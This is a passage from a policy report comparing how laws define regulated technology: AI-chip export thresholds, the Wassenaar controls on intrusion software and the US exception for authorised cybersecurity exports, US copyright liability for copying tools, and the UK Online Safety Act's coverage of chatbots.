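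The line matters less for what an agent can do. A platform hosted in Shanghai could give a customer in Berlin the same browser, email account and payment card as one hosted in Frankfurt. If the platform used restricted technology, the Frankfurt version could need permission while the Shanghai version did not. The customer and the people who received the agent's emails might not notice any difference.

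It is also unclear how the line would apply to a product whose parts are in different countries. A company might keep its model in China but run the orchestration layer and credential store in Germany. The access exclusion would seem to cover the customer's use of the model, but the orchestration software could contain restricted technology. A customer could also use the model's answers to help train a competing model, which would then acquire some of the original's abilities without the customer receiving a copy of it.

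The United States has taken nearly the opposite approach to remote access, because it wants to stop Chinese companies from using powerful chips as well as from possessing them. China's proposal is still a draft, though EconoTimes reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published.

### What a number buys and what it costs

A numerical limit gives companies more certainty than most of the tests for money transmitters or brokers. A designer can calculate a chip's TPP and density before manufacturing it, and an official with the same specifications should get the same result. Relabelling also achieves little at the top of the scale, where a data-centre chip with a TPP of 15,000 would still need a licence for export to China even if its maker called it a gaming card.

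A rule can contain precise numbers and still be hard to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that other companies might "over-comply" by stopping lawful exports. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also replaced a phrase covering any other listed product that met or exceeded the chip parameters, because exporters had found it confusing and perhaps impossible to apply. The revised rule names nine other entries that can include such products. Software companies would probably find a broad capability test even harder to apply, since exporters struggled with one for hardware that has published specifications.

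The most obvious drawback of performance thresholds is that chipmakers can design chips to stay within them. The A800, the 4090D and the H20 all complied with the rules in force when Nvidia introduced them, yet all remained useful for AI. The thresholds still had some effect, since the H20 was much worse than the H100 for training, which the 2023 rule mainly aimed to limit. But each rule measured only some of the features that made a chip valuable, so Nvidia could cut those and keep the rest. Measuring more features would leave less room for this but make the rule more complicated.

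Fixed limits also become outdated. The A100, introduced in 2020, had a TPP slightly above 4,800, and by 2023 a gaming card exceeded that figure. The 2026 limit for case-by-case review is more than four times as high. That increase was partly a political decision about trade with China, but any limit that stays unchanged will gradually cover more ordinary products.

Many buyers of chips above a performance threshold pose no military risk. Under the 2023 threshold, an RTX 4090 for a Chinese gamer was restricted like one for a military laboratory until someone examined the buyer. Under the November 2026 rule, a Brazilian hospital that wants advanced chips for medical research may have to wait while its supplier obtains a licence. Exceptions can help such buyers, but officials must then ask about purpose and identity, which a simple number was supposed to make unnecessary.

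Agent infrastructure has no established equivalent of TPP. A legislator could choose a spending limit, the number of sub-agents or the number of actions an agent may take without approval. Each is easy to count, but much easier to change than a chip's performance. Nvidia had to develop and sell a different chip to get below 4,800, whereas a platform could lower its spending limit in a few minutes, or let an agent split one large purchase into several small ones. A partial remedy, based on the US rule on linked data centres, would be to add up an agent's payments across connected accounts over a fixed period and check the total again whenever its permissions change.

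## Hacking tools: the export control on intrusion software

Since 2013 an international export-control list has covered some tools for breaking into computers. It defines them by their technical behaviour, with no numerical threshold like those for AI chips. The first version also covered much of what security companies do to protect computers, because attackers and defenders use many of the same tools. Governments spent years fixing this, mostly by adding exceptions that depend on who receives a tool and why.

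### The 2013 list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all EU members, that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The lists have no legal force in a country until it implements them in its own law. Some countries do this automatically. Israel is not a member, but its export law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*.

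Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) traces the control on hacking tools to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, one for systems that monitor internet traffic and one for "intrusion software". The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013), dated 4 December, lists three new entries for intrusion software, covering equipment (4.A.5), software (4.D.4) and technology (4.E.1.c), the export-law term for technical know-how.

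To count as intrusion software, a program must meet two conditions:

- its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures;
- it extracts or changes data on the device, or changes the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, copy-protection software and software that owners install to track their devices.

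The entries for equipment and software cover products that create intrusion software, deliver it, or control it after it has infected a device, but not the intrusion software itself. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), the British official John King gives two reasons for leaving it out: each instance is different, and any infected device could be an export violation. A traveller who flew from London to Tokyo with spyware on her phone, for example, would have exported it without knowing.

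A surveillance company needs an export licence to sell a foreign police force a console that builds an infected attachment, sends it to a suspect's phone and then controls which messages the hidden program copies. King's examples of controlled products are a commercial malware toolkit for law enforcement and software for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems to find weak points. The control does not cover malware samples or open-source penetration-testing software. The open-source tools are exempt because the Wassenaar lists exclude software "in the public domain", so two tools with the same functions can have different legal status if only one has been published.

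### Tools that attackers and defenders share

Modern computers have defences against hostile code, such as blocking stored data from running as a program and shuffling the locations of programs in memory so that attackers cannot easily find them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, often by getting around such defences and letting an outsider control a program. A researcher may write an exploit to convince a software company that a flaw is serious, and that code can fit the definition of intrusion software just as a criminal's does. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) observes that the control implicitly reached vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

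The overlap extends to other common tasks.

| Technical behaviour | An attacker's reason | A defender's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in a program | To break in | To show the program's maker that the flaw is real |
| Control a hidden program on another computer | To steal files | To test whether a client's staff would notice |
| Change how a running program behaves | To take it over | To check it for malware |
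| Send new code to a distant device | To install spyware | To install a security update |

The two columns usually differ in whether the computer's owner consented, which nobody can tell by examining the code. The 2013 definition did not mention consent.

### The US proposal of 2015

On 20 May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which proposed requiring a licence to export items covered by the new entries to any country except Canada. BIS said the controls would cover penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and that controlled technology would include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

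BIS would have looked favourably on some applications, such as those for exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies. By default, it would have denied applications for products with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw with no available fix. Testers need both to imitate a skilled attacker. BIS could also have asked applicants for source code, and almost none of the usual licence exceptions would have applied.

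BIS received almost 300 comments, which it later summarised in the Federal Register (2021) under three complaints. Many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the products governments wanted to control. Many objected to the burden of licensing legitimate transactions, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple security research. According to Hinck, the security companies Symantec and FireEye pointed out that ordinary protective products also "hook" into a system to modify its code. The rules could have required a researcher to get a licence before sharing an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office, because US law treats giving technology to a foreign national as an export.

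Human rights groups had campaigned for controls on spyware but disagreed about this version. The digital-rights group Access Now reviewed the technical documentation of existing products and found the two Wassenaar additions narrowly tailored. But Hinck reports that human rights and internet freedom groups joined industry in opposing the American proposal. Joint recommendations on the website of the think tank New America had favoured a dedicated control on surveillance technology, on the grounds that general export controls were "ill-equipped" for it. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how the United States would apply the list, though some was about the list itself.

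### The amendments of 2016 and 2017

The United States dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members. The negotiations produced three main changes.

The original entries covered products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it. The second phrase arguably applied to laboratory tools that exchanged data with captured malware. The members replaced both phrases with "command and control", which describes the attacker's console more closely.

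They also exempted software that only delivers updates, provided that the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises each update and the updated software is neither intrusion software nor a tool for commanding it. Finally, they exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

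The Federal Register dates all three changes to December 2017, but the first was probably made a year earlier. King's slides from July 2017 already contain "command and control", and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for that December lists only the new notes and definitions. The December 2016 meeting is usually remembered as a failure for the United States. In the *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*, Congressman Jim Langevin said he was "deeply disappointed", particularly about the control on technology, which the meeting did not change.

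Agreement was slow partly because the members defined legal terms differently. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the US delegation, told CyberScoop that "ninety percent of the work was negotiating the definitions." For example, "technology" includes software in some countries but not in others.

### The US rule of 2021 and its licence exception

BIS published an interim rule on 21 October 2021, and the controls took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The rule adopts the amended entries and adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). A company that meets the exception's conditions can export a controlled tool without applying to BIS.

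Whether ACE is available depends first on the destination and the recipient.

| Recipient of a penetration-testing tool | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| A private company in Germany | Yes |
| A private company in China | Generally not, but yes if it is a bank, insurer, hospital or US subsidiary, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A government agency in China | No |
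| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |

The exporter also can't use ACE in any country if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of information or a system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The US exception therefore depends on consent, which was missing from the 2013 definition. For example, an exporter can use ACE to send a German bank a tool for testing its own network. If the exporter knows that the German police will use the same tool to read suspects' messages secretly, it needs a licence or another exception, even if a court has approved the surveillance.

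The interim rule drew only 12 comments, which BIS answered in the Federal Register (2022) when it amended the rule on 26 May. Some commenters found the definitions of disclosure and incident response too narrow, because researchers also share information to prevent attacks or study techniques, without trying to fix a particular flaw. BIS replied that much of this activity needed no licence anyway and promised more guidance. Another commenter objected that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher was working for a government before discussing a flaw. BIS agreed that they sometimes would, but kept the requirement so that governments could not obtain tools through intermediaries.

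BIS expected the rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520 for the time spent on forms. One commenter called this a gross underestimate. The figure leaves out the work of classifying products and checking customers, which exporters must do even when they don't need a licence.

The 2022 amendments also closed a loophole. US rules place some tools with encryption functions in a separate category, with its own licence exception. That exception had no bar on unauthorised use, so a seller could have escaped the bar in ACE by adding encryption to a hacking tool. BIS added an equivalent bar to the encryption exception. Before that change, a company could have avoided a restriction by adding a capability to its product, whereas Nvidia avoided one by reducing the capability of its chips for China.

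### How US law decides what is "specially designed"

The definition of intrusion software and the entries for the tools that command it both depend on the term "specially designed". The Wassenaar list does not define the term, but section 772.1 of the US Export Administration Regulations defines it with a two-step test. The first step brings an item within the definition, and the second may exclude it.

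An item is covered if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a list entry describes. Parts, accessories and software are also covered if they are for use in or with a listed product. Six exclusions, simplified in the table, can then release parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, but not complete machines.

| Step | Rule | What the answer depends on |
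|---|---|---|
| Catch | Properties peculiarly responsible for the listed function | The object |
| Catch | For use in or with a listed product | The object's relation to another product |
| Release | Officials have formally classified it outside the control | An earlier government decision |
| Release | A simple part, such as a screw or spring | The object |
| Release | Equivalent to an item already in production for an unlisted or lightly controlled product | The object and the market |
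| Release (three versions) | Developed for general use, for both listed and unlisted products, or only for products with light controls or none | The developer's knowledge at the time, as documents show |

A company's help desk might use a program to see an employee's screen, move files and run commands. A spy could use similar functions to direct malware. An official would first consider whether the program has properties peculiarly responsible for commanding intrusion software, such as a way to hide its traffic from antivirus products. If it does, the developer might still win release from the control by showing that it created the program for general use.

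The proof must be documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. Without them, a company cannot use the releases based on knowledge. This makes relabelling much harder than under the EU AI Act, where a provider can change a product's intended purpose by rewriting its manual. If a company built a hacking tool and later wrote design notes describing it as a help-desk program, those notes would not count. The company could, however, prepare misleading documents from the start, and an official would then have to compare them with the product. The entries also cover software "modified" for commanding intrusion software, so innocent origins probably would not protect a tool that its maker later adapted for that purpose.

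### Catch-all controls and Article 5

Any control list leaves gaps, because companies can invent products that it doesn't describe and buyers can misuse products that nobody thought worth listing. A catch-all control fills some of these gaps by covering unlisted items when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or when the government informs the exporter of one. Under US law, a company needs a licence to export even ordinary laboratory equipment if it knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. The duty here depends on what the exporter knows, since the equipment's capabilities are the same for every customer.

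The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls, so the hacking tools it lists need a licence. Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation adds a catch-all control for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The European Commission (2016) had proposed new rules partly to prevent human rights violations resulting from the misuse of surveillance and intrusion systems.

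Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence if a national authority informs it that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks make it aware of such an intention, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such an intention.

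The Commission's guidelines of October 2024 explain how exporters should apply these words. A product is specially designed for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development and design, even if it has other uses. Awareness means actual knowledge that misuse is intended, not just that it is possible, but exporters must take steps to find out. Warning signs include marketing that promotes covert surveillance and reports that buyers have misused similar products. Facial recognition and location tracking may qualify, depending on their design.

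Article 5 is therefore narrower than the term "catch-all" suggests. It would normally not cover a general database, even if the seller knew that secret police would use it to keep files on dissidents, because the maker did not design it for covert surveillance. Knowledge is also hard to prove. Buyers seldom admit to planning repression, and the same police unit may use one product against both kidnappers and journalists. An exporter that makes few enquiries has less to report, which is why the guidelines strongly emphasise checking customers.

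### Effect on spyware sales

There is little evidence on whether any of these controls reduced spyware sales. Hinck reports that the EU listed intrusion software in 2015 and that revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued afterwards. The listing therefore did not solve the problem, but some of the sales may have been older or licensed, and nobody has a reliable count of the deals that companies abandoned or governments refused.

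An export control does not necessarily reduce sales, because it requires sellers to get permission rather than banning exports. Israel's defence ministry approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which researchers later found on the phones of journalists and activists. Controls do let prosecutors act against unlicensed exports. In May 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without the necessary export licence. But one prosecution, a decade after the Wassenaar decision, is little evidence of how many other companies complied.

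### Was the mechanism or the drafting at fault?

Critics of mechanism-based rules can point out that the technical definition of intrusion software stayed almost the same. Researchers got relief mostly through exceptions that depend on why they share information, who receives it and whether a system's owner has agreed. On this view, a better description of the code would not have been enough, because a penetration tester and a thief may run the same program.

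The opposing view is that governments wrote the first version badly. "Command and control" still describes what software does, and it fits spyware consoles better than "communication with" did. The exceptions for disclosure and incident response left the basic export control in place, and comments on the US rules fell from almost 300 to 12. That drop is some evidence for this view, though the second comment period was shorter and people who had already won the main argument had less reason to write. Hinck also doubted in 2018 that the amendments had narrowed the definition enough for security products outside the two exceptions.

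The criticism of the mechanism seems stronger for know-how and exploits, where attackers and defenders may exchange the same material. Better drafting helped more with finished products, since a console for managing hundreds of hidden infections has features that an update service does not need. Officials still had to look into purpose or consent in both cases, which made the rule less predictable for exporters.

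Agent platforms raise the same difficulty, since a coding agent that can test its user's network may be able to attack someone else's. Unlike an exporter that ships a tool and never sees it again, the platform's provider can require the user to prove control of the target system before the agent starts a test, for instance by placing a code on the target website.

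## Copying tools: capability, design and marketing in copyright law

A video recorder can make pirate copies of a film or record a football match to watch later. US courts have therefore had to decide when a company that sells a copying tool is responsible for what its customers do with it. Under Supreme Court decisions, the tool's capability can protect the company, because selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself prove that the seller wanted anyone to break the law. But a company can lose this protection by promoting the unlawful use. A separate rule bans some tools for breaking digital locks, based on their design, commercial uses or marketing.

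### Liability for what other people do

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. If a band plays copyrighted songs without permission, the band infringes directly, but the dance hall that hired it to entertain paying customers may be liable too. A landlord who only rents out the room for a fixed sum usually isn't liable.

The Copyright Act does not expressly create this kind of liability, so the courts developed it. A casebook from Duke Law (2014) describes the two main forms as courts then understood them. *Contributory* liability applied to someone who knew of an infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. *Vicarious* liability applied to someone who had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. Both require direct infringement by someone.

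### The Betamax case

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They wanted damages and a court order to stop sales or make Sony disable the recording of copyrighted broadcasts. An appeals court held Sony liable because copying such broadcasts was the machine's main use.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). The majority held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It adapted this test from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary component is not liable just because some buyers use it in a patented invention. Otherwise the patent's owner could control trade in goods that the patent does not cover. Universal and Disney owned well under 10% of television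 programming, and a ban on the Betamax would also have stopped people from taping everyone else's programmes.

The lawful use that decided the case was "time-shifting", or recording a programme to watch it once later. Some copyright owners did not object to this, including the main sports leagues and Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's programme. A Los Angeles educational station permitted at least some home taping of 58% of the programmes in its guide. The majority found that time-shifting without the owner's permission was still "fair use", which needs no consent. It did not say how much lawful use is required, because time-shifting was plainly sufficient.

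The test depended on what Sony's machine could do, not on the instruction booklet's warning that unauthorised recording might be illegal. An additional capability helped Sony as long as it was lawful, whereas under the export controls on chips and hacking tools, additional capability can bring a product within the rule.

### Grokster and the evidence of intent

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Universities, companies and libraries used similar networks for lawful purposes. But a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast disputed the figure, though they conceded that most downloads infringed copyright.

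The companies had no central server and could not see which files people copied. An appeals court held that they were not liable because the software had substantial lawful uses and they did not know of specific infringements in time to act. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a company is liable for inducement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and users then infringe.

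The Court relied on several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the companies did | How the Court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Target customers | Both pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. Grokster put codes in its website to attract people searching for "Napster". | It indicated that infringement was the main aim |
| Advertising | StreamCast drafted an advertisement calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster". Grokster's newsletter promoted access to popular copyrighted music. | Advertising is the classic proof of inducement, and drafts counted even if StreamCast never released them |
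| Internal messages | StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". | They revealed StreamCast's purpose |
| Help for users | Both answered emails from people who wanted to play copyrighted films they had downloaded. | It encouraged infringement, though ordinary technical support would not be enough for liability |
| Lack of safeguards | Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast blocked outsiders it suspected of monitoring its network. | It supported the other evidence but would not be enough alone |
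| Business model | Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. | It supported the other evidence but would not be enough alone |

In the Betamax case, the studios could prove only that Sony sold a recorder and knew that some customers would misuse it, and the Court refused to infer a bad purpose from that. In *Grokster*, the companies' own descriptions and business models mattered because they helped to show what the companies intended. A university could presumably have distributed the same software for sharing research data without becoming liable.

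The Court did not decide whether the software would have passed the Betamax test without this evidence, and two groups of three justices disagreed. Justice Breyer thought it would have. He estimated that about 10% of the files were lawful, close to the 9% or so of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had authorised, and he expected lawful uses to grow. Justice Ginsburg found the evidence of lawful use mostly anecdotal and wanted the lower court to reconsider the question. A test of capability can be hard to apply even when everyone agrees on what the software does.

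### Cox v. Sony

Sony was on the other side in the next major case, when its music company and other copyright owners sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the copyright owners had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to infringe. In that time Cox ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

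An appeals court threw out the award and the finding of vicarious liability, because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. But it upheld contributory liability on the ground that Cox kept serving customers it knew would infringe. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reversed that part on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

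- the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*;
- the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged piracy through warnings and suspensions rather than promoting it, and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it did not make Cox liable.

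The copyright owners also pointed to a 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects internet providers from some claims if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. They argued that Congress would not have offered this protection unless providers could otherwise be liable. The majority replied that the law only adds defences and does not create liability.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's view that there were only two routes to liability. She thought the earlier cases left room for others, such as aiding and abetting. She would have ruled for Cox because the notices identified only a connection, so Cox did not know who in a household or college had infringed. She warned that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who said that another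 company had cut him off for years of piracy.

SCOTUSblog calls this disagreement "a narrow one", but it could decide cases in which a provider knows exactly who is breaking the law. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which anyone who knew of infringement and materially contributed to it was liable. He expects copyright owners to ask Congress for a new law but doubts it could agree on one.

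The Betamax and *Grokster* rules both still apply, but they used to be two applications of a wider doctrine and are now the only grounds for contributory liability in copyright. The U.S. Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability, so a company that can supervise its users and profits directly from their infringement may still be vicariously liable.

### Three tests for tools that break digital locks

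The 1998 law also bans trade in certain tools. Its section 1201(a)(2) concerns "technological measures" that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption on a film or a password for a newspaper's website. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, nobody may make, import, offer or provide a product, service or component that meets any one of three tests:

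- **(A) Design:** its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent such a measure.
- **(B) Commercial use:** it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than circumvention.
- **(C) Marketing:** the seller markets it for circumvention, or a partner does so with the seller's knowledge.

Suppose a company sells a tool that opens web pages, clicks links and fills in forms. Its engineers built it to check online shops for errors, and nearly all its customers use it for that. The company then advertises that the tool can also get past newspapers' paywalls. If the paywalls qualify as access controls, and no exception applies, the advertisement makes the sale unlawful. The table compares this tool with a program that only strips the encryption from e-books but is advertised by its maker as a "reading aid".

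| Test | Website tester advertised for beating paywalls | E-book decryption program advertised as a reading aid |
|---|---|---|
| Primarily designed to circumvent? | No | Yes |
| Little other commercial purpose? | No | Yes |
| Marketed for circumvention? | Yes | No |
| Does the ban apply? | Yes | Yes |

The tests are joined by "or", so meeting any one of them is enough for a violation. The company that sells the website tester could probably comply by withdrawing the advertisement, as long as no partner was still making the same promise. The maker of the e-book program would have to change the product.

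Section 1201 is stricter than contributory liability in two ways. Under *Grokster*, a copyright owner must show that users actually infringed, whereas Section 1201 bans making or offering the tool. Its second test also gives less weight to potential uses. A product whose lawful uses are plausible but still rare might pass the Betamax test, which depends on what the product is *capable* of, yet have only "limited" commercial purpose today.

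### Bad descriptions count for more than good ones

In both areas of law, a bad description can make a company liable for a product it could otherwise sell freely. A sober description helps a company whose product has substantial lawful uses, because it leaves little evidence of bad intent, but it won't prevent liability for a product with almost no lawful use. Grokster emailed warnings to some users after copyright owners complained, but it never blocked anyone, and the warnings did not outweigh the other evidence.

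Relabelling is therefore less useful to a copyright defendant than to an AI provider under the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, where a disclaimer counts unless the provider's marketing contradicts it. A copyright defendant's old advertisements and emails also remain evidence after it rewrites its website. In *Grokster*, the unlawful conduct included distributing the software as well as encouraging its misuse, so a company could not necessarily escape liability by showing that most users had never seen an advertisement.

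However, a rule about intent favours companies that are careful about what they write down. A competitor with the same software but a plainer website and more discreet executives would have been much harder to sue than StreamCast. *Cox* increases this advantage, because a copyright owner can no longer rely instead on proof that the company knew what its users were doing.

### Protecting new tools or protecting copyright

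Breyer's opinion in *Grokster* (WIPO text) gives the main argument for protecting general-purpose tools. Under a clear test, developers can tell before launch whether selling a product could ruin them. If courts weighed good uses against bad ones case by case, inventors would have to guess the result, and they could owe up to $30,000 for each infringed work even if the infringement wasn't wilful. Judges are also poorly placed to assess technology. The two sides disagreed about whether filtering was feasible, and several computer scientists supported the software companies. Early usage figures may also mislead, since the Betamax decision did not mention home video rental, which later became an industry.

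Breyer added that copyright owners had other remedies, such as suing the people who copied their works. After they began suing in 2003, the number of Americans downloading files fell from about 35 million to 23 million within a year. Cheap, lawful music services were also growing.

Copyright owners reply that suing individuals cannot work on this scale. The majority in *Cox* ruled against them but accepted that suing individuals "does little to stem the tide". In *Grokster*, copyright owners had asked the Court to withdraw protection from products that people use "principally" to infringe. Ginsburg did not adopt that test but stressed that the law owes copyright owners effective, not merely symbolic, protection. In *Cox*, Sotomayor objected that internet providers no longer have any legal reason to act against piracy.

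The case for protection was strongest for the Betamax, because Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale and could not have stopped them from misusing it. Cox could suspend a connection but could not see who was using it. The provider of a hosted agent platform may know much more, since it can see from its records which account told an agent to copy which file. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, that knowledge would not make the provider contributorily liable. Under Sotomayor's approach it might, if the provider knew that a particular customer was infringing and kept the agent running.

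## Online services: definitions based on what users can do

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to a website or app if its users can come across one another's content, whatever the provider calls the service. This test covers both large social networks and small volunteer forums, but it has left out some AI chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar test, with an exception for minor features. EU judges also had to decide whether Uber and Airbnb were only intermediaries, as both companies claimed. They decided based on how much influence each company had over the service its customers were paying for.

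### The UK test

The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a "user-to-user service" as an internet service on which content from one user "may be encountered by another user, or other users". The definition applies even if nobody has shared anything, "as long as a service has a functionality that allows such sharing", and regardless of what proportion of the content comes from users. A recipe site that adds a message board therefore becomes a user-to-user service when the board opens, before anyone has posted.

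Section 233 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines "functionality" for these services as including any feature that enables "interactions of any description between users". It also lists 13 things a feature may let users do, such as creating an anonymous profile, sending a direct message, reacting with an emoji, sharing a location or following a link to another site. This is close to a list of affordances, because it describes what people can do on the service rather than how the software works.

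The Act also covers search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the UK media regulator that enforces the Act, says in its *Overview of regulated services* that a service that fits more than one of these descriptions has the duties of each. The Act applies to foreign services that have a significant number of UK users, target the UK market, or pose a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK.

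### How functionalities affect a provider's duties

Every provider in scope must assess the risk that people will use its service for illegal activity. Ofcom sets out the evidence on what makes services dangerous in its Register of Risks, and it publishes shorter Risk Profiles that providers must consult. A provider checks which of the listed features its service has and considers the harms associated with each. Direct messages, for example, raise the risk that an adult will groom a child. The provider then judges how serious each risk is on its own service and decides how to address it.

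Functionalities also help determine which large services have extra duties. The government set the thresholds in 2025, and Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists the services that meet them.

| Category | Average monthly UK users | What the service must offer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | A system that recommends content | YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp (by either Category 1 route) |
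| 1 | More than 7 million | A system that recommends content, and a way to forward or share other users' posts | As above |
| 2A | More than 7 million | A search engine, except for some that cover a single topic | Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT Search |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Private messages between users | Discord, Airbnb, Strava, Uber Eats |

A food delivery app and a fitness tracker are in the same category as Discord because their users can also message one another. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that the thresholds depend only on user numbers and features, so being on the register does not mean a service is risky.

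Wikipedia is not on the register, although it has at least 25.5 million monthly UK users. The foundation that runs it challenged the thresholds in court because Category 1 duties on verifying users' identities could disrupt the work of its volunteer editors, but it lost in August 2025. Ofcom has since put Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which have no additional duties.

### Why some chatbots escaped

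Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) gives three conditions under which a chatbot falls outside the Act: users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. If a chatbot met all three, its provider had no duties under the Act for it, even if the chatbot was very popular or encouraged a user to commit suicide.

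DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, acknowledges in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ministers had already admitted the problem in March 2026, when they referred to the Online Safety Act's "uneven application" to generative AI in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026).

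The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers close the gap by regulation. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) notes that the power extends to any internet service capable, in whole or in part, of producing AI-generated content. This capability test is much broader than the one for search services, and could cover a translation tool or an email program that suggests replies. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) anticipates this by allowing for exemptions and thresholds.

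On 8 December 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. It runs until 26 January 2027, and regulations are due later that year. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom and are asking only how to close the gap. DCMS includes "tools that act on a user's behalf" among the services under discussion, so the rules may cover AI agents. But the power concerns only illegal content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate certain serious offences, so an agent that booked the wrong hotel would not break the rules.

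The gap shows that a functionality test can go out of date. Parliament described the two things that mattered most about online services in 2023, sharing and searching, and chatbots then became popular without needing either. A provider could also have left the Act's scope by switching off web search and sharing. Unlike renaming the product, this would have made it less useful, but it would not have made the chatbot's own answers safer.

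### The EU's exception for minor features

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all the services it covers since February 2024, defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at its users' request. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, so private messaging does not make a service an online platform in the EU. In the UK, it can put a service in Category 2B.

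The EU definition also leaves out some public features. A provider can rely on this exception only if:

- the feature is minor and purely ancillary to another service, or a minor functionality of the main service;
- for objective and technical reasons, people cannot use it without that other service;
- the provider has not integrated it into the other service as a way to circumvent the Act.

The Act's example is the comments section of an online newspaper. Readers' comments are public, but they are secondary to the articles, for which the publisher is responsible. Comments on a social network do not qualify, because publishing what users write is a large part of what the network does.

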